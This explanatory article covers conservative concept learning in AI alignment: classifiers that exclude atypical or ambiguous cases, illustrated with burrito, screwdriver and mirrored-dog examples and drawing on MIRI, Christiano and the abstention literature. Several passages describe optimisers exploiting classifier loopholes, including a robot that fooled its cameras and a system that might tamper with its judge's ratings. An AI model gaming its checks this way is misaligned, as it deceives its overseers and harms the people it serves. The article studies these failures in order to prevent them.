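# Conservative concept learning: training classifiers that exclude atypical examples and edge cases

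## What a conservative concept is and why ordinary training does not produce one

In machine learning, a conservative concept is a learned category narrow enough to leave out atypical and doubtful cases, yet broad enough to admit new ordinary instances. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and in 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included it as one of eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where Yudkowsky works. They asked how to train a classifier that forms useful concepts but excludes highly atypical examples and edge cases.

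An edge case is an item that satisfies a learned rule, or nearly does, but differs from ordinary instances in a way that may matter. Many classifiers receive few edge cases because the photographs or e-mails they sort resemble their training data. Edge cases become more common when a system selects or builds items because the classifier will accept them. They are often easier to produce than ordinary instances, so a system that searches for the easiest acceptable item tends to find them.

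For example, an automated kitchen might assemble burritos and be allowed to serve only those that its classifier accepts as safe. The concept is the set of all safe burritos. The kitchen records each burrito's ingredients, weight, temperature and hours since cooking. The classifier can accept a burrito, reject it, or abstain by giving no verdict. Accepting a burrito means classifying it as a definite instance of the concept. Burritos that are not accepted go to a fallback, which is the bin for rejected burritos and a human cook's decision for the rest.

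### Learning a rule from examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses papayas to introduce classification. A learner receives a finite list of papayas, each described by features such as colour and softness and labelled tasty or not tasty. The tasty papayas are the positive examples and the others are the negative examples. The learner has to use this list to produce a rule that labels new papayas.

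A learning method chooses its rule from a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules open to it, such as all rules of the form "tasty if the softness lies between a and b". The rules in the class that label every training example correctly are the consistent hypotheses, and there are usually many of them. Suppose the safe burritos in the training set were all less than one hour old and the unsafe ones all more than eight. "Safe if under two hours old" and "safe if under seven" are both consistent hypotheses, but they label a five-hour-old burrito differently. Since the training examples don't determine which label is right, the choice depends on the learning method's built-in preferences, known as its inductive bias.

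A learner could avoid the choice by memorising its training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that stores every e-mail a user has marked as spam. It never misjudges a stored message, but it has no basis for judging a message once a spammer changes a word. A burrito-making system that memorised would likewise accept only exact copies of its training burritos.

To score a classifier one needs a few ratios. Say the kitchen assembles 100 candidates, of which 80 are in fact safe, with these (invented) results:

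| | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 57 | 3 | 20 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The three unsafe burritos in the first column are false acceptances. Precision is the share of accepted items that are true instances, here 57 out of 60, or 95%. Recall is the share of true instances that the classifier accepts, here 57 out of 80, or about 71%. Coverage is the share of all inputs that it labels, here 75 out of 100. The standard formalism, summarized in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), represents a classifier that can abstain as a pair of functions (f, g), where f predicts a label and g determines whether to release the prediction. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers the error rate on the released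 predictions.

A conservative concept accepts lower recall in exchange for higher precision. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk for a general audience, gives the example of a system that may wrongly exclude some perfectly good sandwiches, which is a less risky mistake than admitting a toxic one.

Precision also depends on what share of the candidates are safe. The kitchen's classifier accepts about 71% of safe burritos and 15% of unsafe ones. If only 20 of 100 candidates are safe and those rates stay the same, it accepts roughly 14 safe burritos and 12 unsafe ones, so precision drops from 95% to 54%. Precision can fall further when a planner picks its own candidates, because the planner may find one unsafe recipe that passes and keep cooking it. High precision on a held-out sample of ordinary burritos is therefore weak evidence of high precision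 when a planner is searching for recipes.

### Odd numbers, primes and the sixth burrito

In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky starts from a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit all seven answers:

| Rule | New numbers it accepts | Yudkowsky's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 | Simple |
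| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 | Slightly more complicated, even more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None | Conservative but not simple |

A learner that chooses the simplest rule fitting the data will choose "all odd numbers". It will then classify numbers like 9^999 as positive, even though they share little with the positive examples besides being odd. A companion article, Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, defines a conservative boundary as one that is relatively simple and classifies as few things as possible as positive. The simplicity condition excludes a rule that just lists the positive examples, and the second condition excludes "all odd numbers".

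Between those ends the definition leaves a lot open. It does not fix how much simplicity to give up for how much narrowness. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary in which one writes the rule, and a learner that had to spell out what a prime number is might well find the list of four numbers shorter. (Statistics offers one way to settle the trade, by asking how probable each rule makes the answers observed.)

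The game illustrates a worry about goals. One very early proposal for alignment was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. The classic objection is that a powerful system would cover everything within reach in microscopic smiley faces, because these satisfy the simple rule and far more of them fit into the available matter. A simple and conservative concept might instead include only smiles attached to real human heads. Yudkowsky presents this as closer to the intended goal and as one safety component among others, not as a solution to alignment.

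The burrito problem raises the same worry. The task is to get an AI to make something that really is a burrito and is safe to eat, after showing it five burritos and five non-burritos. Its concept must be broad enough to include a sixth burrito that is not molecularly identical to any of the five, and narrow enough to exclude one laced with botulinum toxin. If none of the five negative examples contained the toxin, a rule can separate the ten items without excluding poison. The trainers could add a burrito with botulinum toxin, labelled negative, but the system might then still accept ricin, and after a ricin example it might still accept radioactive iodine-131. They would have to think of every poison in advance. Conservatism is meant to reduce that work by using the positive examples, which happen not to be poisonous, to exclude anything that differs enough from them, whether or not anyone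 foresaw it.

A conservative concept prevents poisoning only if its boundary is drawn around the right kind of object. Two burritos can produce identical camera images when only one is poisonous, so a kitchen whose system had only a camera could draw a very tight boundary around images of safe burritos and still serve poisonous ones. Yudkowsky therefore argues for drawing the boundary around the causes of the images, meaning the burritos themselves as the system models them. The record of ingredients and storage times helps the system distinguish burritos that look the same, but only as far as the record is complete and accurate.

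### Ten thousand screwdrivers

Taylor and colleagues posed the problem with far more data. Their system receives 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of non-screwdrivers, which in the simplest version are detailed 3D scans. Its operators then tell it to make screwdrivers, and they want fairly average ones.

If the system learns the simplest description that separates the two sets, it may admit extremely tiny screwdrivers. These can be cheaper and easier to make, so a system that gives any weight to cost will make them. If it learns the smallest possible concept, it accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. It may then report that it cannot make any screwdrivers, because it cannot reproduce any of the originals to the precision of the scan. The useful concept lies between these two extremes. Both extremes score perfectly on the training data, so training accuracy does not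 help to find the useful concept, however large the training set.

### Why training settles on the simple rule

An obvious repair is to punish false acceptances harder. Readers of the Arbital article suggested roughly this, with a training loss of the form

loss = 100(1 − λ)·FP + (1 − λ)·FN + λ·C

where FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, C measures the complexity of the rule, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. The factor of 100 is supposed to make the classifier conservative. But training can measure FP and FN only on the examples it has. Any consistent hypothesis has FP = 0 and FN = 0 there, which leaves loss = λ·C, and the rule with the lowest loss is the simplest one. Replacing 100 by a million changes nothing. Where positive and negative examples overlap, so that no rule in the class is perfect, the heavy penalty does pull the boundary in towards the positives,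 and for many practical problems that is worth having. It does nothing about a poison that appears in no training example.

Yudkowsky replied to the readers that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid false positives. The special difficulty is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the trainers do not know about, which would leave the system without the information to work out what they meant.

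Real neural networks do not minimise a formula with an explicit complexity term of this kind, at least not usually, but they behave somewhat as if they did. Researchers call the tendency simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model it as data compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule and again to describe whatever the rule fails to predict, and it prefers the rule with the smallest total:

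total cost = (length of the rule) + (length of the data, given the rule)

On this account, a network starts with simple shortcuts and moves to more complex features only when there is enough data for the decrease in the second term to outweigh the increase in the first. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a semi-synthetic benchmark went through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

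In the kitchen example, adding "and contains no poison" makes the burrito rule longer. If no training burrito was poisoned, the longer rule predicts the training labels no better than the shorter one, no matter how many examples there are. More data helps only if it includes cases that the shorter rule gets wrong.

The bias can be severe. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises earlier findings that it can lead networks to rely solely on the simplest feature available, and that this worsens the loss of accuracy under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Theory also does not guarantee that the simpler of two perfect fits is the right one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys attempts to explain why networks generalise well and finds that they appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly, without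 proving that this kind of simplicity is connected to generalisation. The preference works well on much ordinary data, which is a reason to keep it in general but a poor reason to trust it on items far from the data.

### What happens to the features that the rule ignores

An overly broad rule does little harm as long as nothing exploits its breadth. Taylor and colleagues took their account of the harm from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

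Suppose six variables describe a burrito: shape, warmth, protein content, weight, preservative level and age of the meat. Suppose also that the simplest separating rule uses only the first three. A planner told to produce accepted burritos as cheaply as possible must keep those three within bounds, but it will set the others solely to minimize cost. It shrinks the weight to a few grams, buys the oldest meat and, if preservative is cheaper than refrigeration, adds a great deal of it. Every burrito passes. The planner can produce unsafe burritos without any intent to harm customers, because the rule doesn't constrain most of what makes a burrito safe.

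Variables go to extremes only if something pushes them there, and in this case cost does. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim, that optimising some variables tends to push the others to extreme values, is not immediately obvious. The claim is likely to hold when a system maximises or minimises a variable up to values that would not occur naturally, but it may not hold when variables need only reach certain plausible values. As its title indicates, the post also counts variance minimisation as dangerous. Still, the contrast between unnatural and plausible values is close to the idea behind conservative concepts, which try to confine the search to plausible values of every feature, including those nobody listed.

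A commenter on Arbital's list of open subproblems relayed a small real example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group had demonstrated a task (putting a block into a slot, as the commenter remembered it), trained a robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it recognised. The robot held the block far from the slot, but positioned so that it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The training had left distance from the camera unconstrained. The researchers apparently fixed the problem by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. This is a good fix for one variable, but it came after somebody had noticed the failure.

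Taylor and colleagues trace the problem to the negative examples used in training. In ordinary use, these only need to resemble the negatives the classifier encounters later. But a system that maximises the probability its classifier assigns will encounter different negatives, the edge cases, which the training set usually represents badly. When they wrote, training on such "adversarial" examples had not solved the problem. People find many weird items hard to label, and networks trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples still had other adversarial examples.

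Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that conservative concepts needed a separate line of work. Christiano (2016) proposed that the system hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not sure the two would differ in practice. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negatives are stale ones, a system could raise its estimate by removing every trace of staleness and then going further in the same direction, past anything a person would recognise as fresh. A good enough mixture of hypotheses might prevent this by including the hypothesis that something too fresh is not a burrito. Yudkowsky allowed that such a mixture might be one way to implement conservatism.

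Three days later Christiano (2016) separated two situations. In the first, people hope that the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about this. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some runnable checking process would approve given enough time. A learner able to learn "definitely a burrito" could then get its reward by making definite burritos, without anyone designing conservatism in. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that no one could fool with poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer, and that this was feasible because a judge that checks 1% of the output can use fifty times the producer's resources on each check. Christiano thought the second situation was more likely but was "certainly not sure".

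Christiano's argument is persuasive when there is a strong judge, since the learner can pick up caution from the judge's verdicts, but the difficulty then shifts to finding such a judge. In the burrito example, the judge is a cook who checks by looking and tasting. The cook would miss a slow poison, and so would any classifier trained on the cook's labels. A narrow concept built from burritos known to be good still offers some protection in that case.

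### Atypical inputs and ambiguous inputs

Two kinds of input call for caution, and they are easily confused. An atypical input is unlike the training examples in some respect, whether or not its correct label is clear. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a penguin, which is an atypical bird but clearly a bird. An ambiguous input is one whose label the training data don't determine. The usual illustration is a story, which Taylor and colleagues call a parable, about an army neural network meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network sorted by brightness. An American tank in sunshine is ambiguous for this network because "sort by tank" and "sort by brightness" fit the training data equally well but give it opposite labels,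 even though the tank and the weather are both familiar.

Ambiguity and atypicality can occur separately. Suppose every safe burrito in the training set was fresh and wrapped in foil, and every unsafe one was stale and wrapped in paper. A fresh burrito in paper is ambiguous because a rule based on freshness accepts it and a rule based on wrapping rejects it, even though both features are common in the training set. A fresh burrito in foil that weighs twice as much as any in the training set is atypical, but both rules accept it. Many inputs are both atypical and ambiguous. MIRI's talk gives the example of a wild cat shown to a classifier trained on house cats and dogs.

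A classifier's confidence is not a safe guide to either property. Yuksekgonul and colleagues show a picture of a toy hog that a network labels with high confidence although its training data contained nothing similar. Across image and text classifiers, they found that predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate than equally confident predictions on typical ones. A kitchen that abstained only when its classifier reported low confidence would still accept some very atypical burritos.

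The literature on abstention makes a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates novelty rejection, when an input is too dissimilar to the training examples, from ambiguity rejection, when the learned model fails to match the true relation in some region. This sense of ambiguity covers more than the tank case, where one labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine refutes the brightness rule. It also includes regions where identical-looking inputs have different labels, and there more examples of the same kind do not help. For instance, no number of labels will separate two burritos that differ only in something the kitchen does not record. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that even a perfect classifier must abstain on some inputs if the label is inherently unpredictable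 from what it can observe.

### Whether "conservative concept" names one thing

Taylor and colleagues suggested defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. This definition can be made into a test, for example by accepting an item only if every hypothesis consistent with the training data classifies it as positive. But they were not yet sure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether concepts that are neither maximally small nor maximally simple, but match people's intuitions about conservatism, form a "natural kind", a category whose members belong together regardless of anyone's interest in them.

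The tiny screwdriver gives some support to the doubt. It is plausibly an unambiguous screwdriver that is simply useless, just as an extremely small sandwich technically counts as a sandwich, according to MIRI's talk. So "unambiguously positive" may include the agenda's own example of what to exclude. Excluding it requires either appealing to typicality, which is a different property, or saying that the intended concept was always "useful screwdriver", in which case the operators have to make the labels reflect usefulness.

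The definition also depends on the hypothesis class. If the class contains every possible rule, then for any burrito outside the training set, some rule consistent with the training data rejects it, so only the training burritos are unambiguous. If the class contains only one consistent rule, nothing is ambiguous, and the few-gram burrito is accepted whenever that rule ignores weight. The designer therefore partly decides which burritos count as unambiguously safe by choosing the hypothesis class before training.

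## Choosing what to accept and how to measure typicality

Before training, a designer has to choose the hypothesis class, how to label the examples, which facts about a burrito to record, and how the classifier should treat a burrito that resembles nothing in the training set.

### Accepting or rejecting by default

A kitchen can withhold only the burritos that are clearly bad, or it can serve only those that are clearly good. These policies agree on familiar burritos but treat new ones in opposite ways. Suppose the kitchen's examples of unsafe burritos cover old meat, undercooking and mould, and one day a dishwasher leaks detergent into the salsa. The burrito is fresh, well cooked and free of mould, so under the first policy the kitchen will serve it. Under the second, the kitchen will withhold it, provided that it records something the detergent changes, such as acidity.

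Here are some invented figures for 1,000 candidates, assuming that both kitchens judge familiar burritos perfectly:

| Kind of candidate | Number | Served if the kitchen blocks only the clearly bad | Served if the kitchen accepts only the clearly good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary and safe | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| New but harmless, such as an unfamiliar cheese | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Familiar fault | 35 | 0 | 0 |
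| Unforeseen poison | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The blocking kitchen has perfect recall and 99.5% precision, while the other has perfect precision and about 94% recall. Blocking might well be the better policy if the worst outcome were mild indigestion. But it poisons few people only because leaks are rare. If detergent made salsa cheaper, a planner minimising cost would put it in every burrito, and the blocking kitchen would serve them all.

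How a classifier treats atypical cases by default depends on which class the designer defines narrowly. If it learns a conservative concept of "unsafe burrito", it accepts atypical burritos by default. In pneumonia screening, where a missed case can be fatal, the designer should instead define "healthy lungs" narrowly, so that atypical scans are not classified as healthy.

An ordinary two-class classifier assigns one of its two labels even to items unlike any in its training data. Its boundary extends through regions without training examples, and a new item there gets the label of whichever side it falls on, though nobody chose that label for it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and then showed them random noise. The networks classified nearly all of it as cats.

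### Positive, negative and doubtful examples

The labelling scheme that takes the least work uses only positive examples, which the kitchen can collect from burritos that customers ate without harm. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of classifiers that can abstain, notes that detecting an ambiguous input requires labels, but detecting an outlier typically doesn't, because it depends only on where the training inputs lie. However, positive examples alone don't show which differences matter. For example, if difference is measured by weight, twenty extra grams of rice change a burrito as much as twenty grams of detergent.

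Negative examples supply some of that information, but somebody has to choose them. *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* gives the example of edible mushrooms, for which the negative examples are inedible mushrooms. They cannot be everything else in the universe, because one could then go on testing new comparisons forever. If the kitchen used bricks and shoes as negatives, the rule "made of food" would perfectly separate them from its burritos. Burritos that sat too long in a faulty refrigerator are far more informative, but they are harder to collect and teach the classifier only about refrigeration.

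The designer can also add a label for doubtful cases, an approach Schuster calls labeled abstention. For a classifier that sorts photographs into four breeds of dog, a person might label blurred photographs, other breeds and cats "abstention". The classifier then learns abstention as it learns any other class.

Schuster gives two drawbacks of labelling by hand. It takes a lot of time, and people often cannot predict which cases the classifier will get wrong, because items that are hard for an algorithm are often easy for a human expert, and vice versa.

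A "doubtful" class creates a further problem for conservative concepts, because the learner generalises it by the same simple rules as the other classes. If a cook labels 200 burritos doubtful because they are lukewarm or have torn tortillas, the learner may reasonably conclude that only lukewarm or torn burritos are doubtful. It would then classify a hot, intact burrito with detergent in it as safe. More labels of this kind will not help until someone thinks of detergent, and by then the cook could label that burrito unsafe. The third label is still useful for doubts that people can foresee, such as those about lukewarm burritos.

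Schuster also describes a way to teach abstention without such labels, by assigning it a small penalty during training, such as 0.2 compared with 1 for a wrong label. The learner then abstains in regions where safe and unsafe examples overlap. But if some rule labels every training burrito correctly, abstaining on any of them only adds to the loss, so training doesn't teach the learner to abstain. The method therefore handles ambiguity that is visible in the training data, but not unforeseen poisons, which don't appear there.

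### Drawing the boundary around causes

A classifier that receives only camera images cannot separate a safe burrito from a poisoned one that looks the same, however much it is trained. The kitchen needs either another measurement, such as a chemical test, or a model of how the burrito was made and stored. If the refrigerator log shows a six-hour power cut, a system that models causes can infer that the meat may have spoiled even though the burrito looks normal. This inference is limited by what the model includes, so a system whose model has no variable for bacterial toxins cannot draw a boundary that excludes burritos containing them.

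Adding measurements does not guarantee that the classifier will use them to detect something new. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that neural networks for detecting unfamiliar items respond mostly to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) builds on this hypothesis and argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by truly novel ones. Such a detector would probably flag a burrito without a tortilla, because a familiar feature is missing. Poison is harder to detect, because a burrito with detergent has all the usual features plus one the network never learned to represent.

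### Typicality depends on the description

A common way to put a number on typicality is to estimate the probability density of the training examples and accept items whose density exceeds a cut-off. The designer might set the cut-off so that the accepted region contains 95% of the probability. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the result depends on how one describes the items, even if the estimate of the density is perfect. When z is a new description of x, the density changes according to

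p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

so it rises where the new description squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart.

Suppose the ages of safe burritos follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so that p(t) = e^(−t). The most typical 95% are those less than 3.0 hours old. If the kitchen records the logarithm of the age instead, the density becomes t·e^(−t), and the most typical 95% are those between about 2.5 minutes and 4.8 hours old. Although both descriptions give the same information about the same burritos, a four-hour-old burrito is atypical in the first and typical in the second, and the reverse is true of a one-minute-old burrito.

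The kitchen could also record each burrito's age as a percentile. The density would then be the same everywhere, so no age would count as more typical than another. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, a similar transformation exists for many features at once, and that another can give each point any chosen density. They also consider a test that accepts items whose log-density is close to the average, which some researchers prefer when there are many features. This test fails too, because every item passes when the density is uniform.

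In ordinary classification, the choice of description should stop mattering given unlimited labelled data and a flexible enough learner, because the labels determine the answer. Typicality has no such labels, so it still depends on the description however much data is available. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers should state their prior knowledge explicitly. For the kitchen, the relevant knowledge is that bacteria in warm food multiply roughly exponentially. An extra hour multiplies their number by about the same factor whether the burrito is one hour old or four. This is a reason to measure age in hours rather than use the logarithm, which compresses the later hours, when the bacteria are most numerous.

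### The mirror-imaged dog and the radioactive burrito

In a more extreme thought experiment, a robot operates on a pet dog. One of its possible plans would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy afterwards, but many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. Even in an autopsy, the organs would look healthy to an owner who had never heard of molecular handedness.

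If a diamond in a vault is mirror-imaged, it is still a diamond in the vault, and its owner has lost nothing. So whether mirror-imaging is harmful depends on what people want from the object, and the examples of healthy dogs and diamonds in vaults may not show what that is. Moving or rotating the dog is also a simple geometric change, but it does no harm. A programmer could add a rule against mirror-imaging, but this helps only with the one transformation the programmer thought of.

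A conservative classifier can reject both mirror images without working out which one is harmful, even though this means rejecting a perfectly good diamond. That gives it an advantage over a classifier that tries to judge correctly whether every possible dog is healthy. But the conservative classifier still has to count handedness as a difference and ignore position. If it counted every difference, it would reject any dog that had moved since the training data were collected. Designers of image classifiers often train on mirrored photographs so that the network ignores the flip, which is sensible for recognising dogs but would be a mistake here. Much of the knowledge of which differences to ignore comes from people's purposes.

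A measure of typicality that counts too many differences can exclude ordinary examples. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain while a system is collecting its example burritos. All the examples share the raised level, so the system learns it as a feature of burritos. By the time the system has to make its own, the radiation has faded. If the examples measured between 109 and 111 on a scale where the normal level is 100, a narrow boundary around them would exclude every ordinary burrito, and recall would fall to zero.

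The kitchen would then serve nothing, which is inconvenient but safe. Armstrong worries about what happens when the system has other options. If some of the example burritos had scraps of tin foil in them, the learned concept would allow metal. The system could then fill its burritos with tiny machines that remove carbon-12 atoms, which raises the share of carbon-14. These burritos would count as possible instances of the concept, while ordinary ones would not. Armstrong was answering a proposal to measure how unnatural a system's options are, and by that measure the machines make things more natural.

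Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, objected that burritos full of machines would be very unnatural, since natural burritos contain none. Armstrong agreed that they would be unnatural, but replied that the learned concept still allowed them while ruling out normal burritos altogether. He conceded that a better example might exist. Taylor's objection seems right in this case, because a reasonable set of features would distinguish a machine from a scrap of foil. But the general point still holds. If the examples share an accidental property, normal cooking will not reproduce it, and only some strange intervention will.

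In a milder version, all the training burritos might contain one supplier's tortillas, and the kitchen might stop when the supplier changes. Collecting examples that vary in harmless ways is a safer fix than deleting the feature that causes the problem, because it widens the boundary only as far as the examples go. If the kitchen stopped recording radioactivity, it would also lose its protection against iodine-131, one of the poisons in Yudkowsky's original problem.

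### Is this just a heavy penalty on false acceptances?

Some readers of Arbital's article suggested a heavy penalty on false acceptances but, as argued in the last section, this penalty loses its effect once a rule fits every training example. One of those readers thought that if conservative concepts involved anything more than the penalty, it must be detecting ambiguity. For ambiguity that the trainers don't know about, Yudkowsky proposed staying very close to the positive examples instead of looking for the simplest way to separate the classes.

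Byrd and Lipton's experiments are a good test of the readers' suggestion, although they were not designed as one. The networks learned from 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with errors on one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. If dogs stand for safe burritos and cats for unsafe ones, a weight of 256 on cats heavily penalizes false acceptances. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network classified as dogs. This was true for new photographs of cats and dogs, images from eight other categories, and random noise. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

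This is probably because the networks had come to fit all their training data. However, Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores some of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same for image networks. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that the weights keep their influence on a linear classifier if the loss shrinks slowly enough as an example moves away from the boundary. But in that case the weights only shift the boundary between the two classes, and the classifier still accepts everything on one side of it, no matter how far from any example.

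There is also evidence that the penalty should not be applied during training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. They also trained networks without the weights and then adjusted the predictions to reflect them. Even on the weighted objective, the adjusted networks' loss was about 7% lower on average over five runs. Autor and colleagues explain that the weights correctly reward the network's choice of answer but can reduce the reward for learning to tell the classes apart. Weighted training did beat ordinary training without the adjustment. For the kitchen, this suggests training the classifier to recognise safe burritos first and applying the caution afterwards.

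A different penalty comes closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. *Open-Category Classification* proposes looking for the smallest and simplest volume that contains the training examples of a class. One way to do this is to add a penalty term for the share of all possible inputs that the classifier accepts. If ages can run from 0 to 24 hours, the last section's rule "safe if under two hours old" accepts 8% of the range, while "safe if under seven" accepts 29%. Both rules are consistent, but the new term favours the first. This answers the readers fairly well. Conservatism can be written as a penalty, but the penalty has to apply to the region the classifier accepts as well as to its mistakes. The size of that region, like typicality, depends on how the inputs are described, so the designer still has to choose the features well.

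### Christiano's two cases

Yudkowsky was puzzled by the pessimism about the first of Christiano's two situations, in which people hope that the concept will generalise as intended. Generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal standard for burritos, which might require a theory of all the poisons that people could detect with enough computing power.

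The mirrored dog supports Christiano's position if a concept must cover every possible case, since the examples don't contain the necessary information. But a conservative concept only has to include a sixth burrito made much like the first five, and can leave the mirror-imaged burrito unclassified. Yudkowsky's position is more plausible for this limited task, although people still have to supply the features.

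The other case, in which some process can check each burrito, depends on the judge. Yudkowsky also asked whether the system could interfere with the judge's ratings instead of making good burritos. Christiano did not think simply asking the judge to evaluate the burrito would work, but he expected that some other strategy would, and called finding it the biggest open problem for the approach. For example, the judge might assess each step of a plan before anyone carries it out, or inspect the computation that produced the plan.

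Christiano suggests checking 1% of the output and using fifty times the producer's resources on each check, which would increase total resource use by only about half. This would work well for training feedback but would protect individual customers poorly. If a kitchen adopts a poisonous recipe and a laboratory tests a random 1% of its burritos, the chance that the first 100 all escape testing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, the kitchen serves 99 poisonous burritos before the first test. Testing every burrito would prevent this, but each test would take fifty times the resources needed to make the burrito.

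A conservative classifier could be useful here even if Christiano is right about the judge. It could be trained on labels from the laboratory's results, then cheaply screen the other 99%, withholding any burrito that differs much from those that passed. If the laboratory has no test for a poison, the classifier could still withhold a poisoned burrito, but only if the kitchen's records show how it differs from burritos known to be safe.

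## Drawing the tightest boundary around the positive examples

Once the kitchen has measured some burritos known to be safe, it can accept the smallest region that contains them all. The hypothesis class determines which regions are available. Learning theory began with a similar idea. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that in 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a learner that received only positive examples, could ask whether particular items belonged to the concept, and had to produce a rule that accepted nothing outside it. Valiant remarked that people may want to discuss the attributes of elephants without discussing the attributes of everything that isn't an elephant.

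### The closure algorithm

Suppose the kitchen measures only temperature and weight, and its five safe burritos are these:

| Burrito | Temperature (°C) | Weight (g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 310 |
| 2 | 66 | 280 |
| 3 | 68 | 340 |
| 4 | 71 | 305 |
| 5 | 74 | 325 |

Suppose also that every hypothesis is a rectangle, meaning a lower and an upper limit on each measurement. The smallest rectangle containing all five burritos runs from 64 to 74 °C and from 280 to 340 g. It accepts a new burrito at 70 °C and 300 g, although no example had either value, and excludes any burrito at 62 °C.

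This is a case of the closure algorithm, which accepts only the items that lie in every hypothesis containing all the positive examples. A class is closed under intersection if the overlap of its hypotheses is always also in the class, as with overlapping rectangles. When the class has this property, the algorithm returns the smallest hypothesis that contains the positives. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes that negative examples don't affect the result.

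If the true concept is in the class, the closure algorithm never makes a false acceptance. The algorithm accepts only the overlap of all hypotheses that contain the positive examples. The true concept is one of these hypotheses, so everything in the overlap is also in the true concept. In such a class, the overlap is also the region where all consistent hypotheses agree on acceptance. The argument makes no assumption about where new burritos come from, so it still holds when a planner searches for burritos that will pass.

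However, requiring the true concept to be in the class is very demanding. Temperature and weight do not reveal detergent in the salsa, so no rectangle in these two measurements separates safe burritos from unsafe ones. The condition can also fail when the ingredients are not contaminated. If heavy burritos need more heat to cook through, a burrito at 64 °C and 340 g may be raw in the middle even though it is inside the rectangle. The kitchen should therefore keep its negative examples as a check. If a burrito known to be unsafe falls inside the smallest rectangle, either a label is wrong or the true concept is not a rectangle in these measurements.

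### How many examples the rectangle needs

When the condition holds, the only mistakes are safe burritos that the rectangle leaves out. *Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (Livni, 2021) shows how many examples are enough to keep the share left out small. Let ε be the largest share of safe burritos that the kitchen is willing to leave out, and δ the largest acceptable chance of leaving out more than that. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the safe burritos that the kitchen will meet later.

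1. Inside the true rectangle, draw a strip along each of the four sides, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the safe burritos.
2. If at least one example falls in each strip, the fitted rectangle reaches into all four. Everything it misses then lies within the strips, which together hold at most ε.
3. The chance that m examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−mε/4).
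4. The chance that they miss at least one of the four strips is at most 4e^(−mε/4). This is no more than δ once m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

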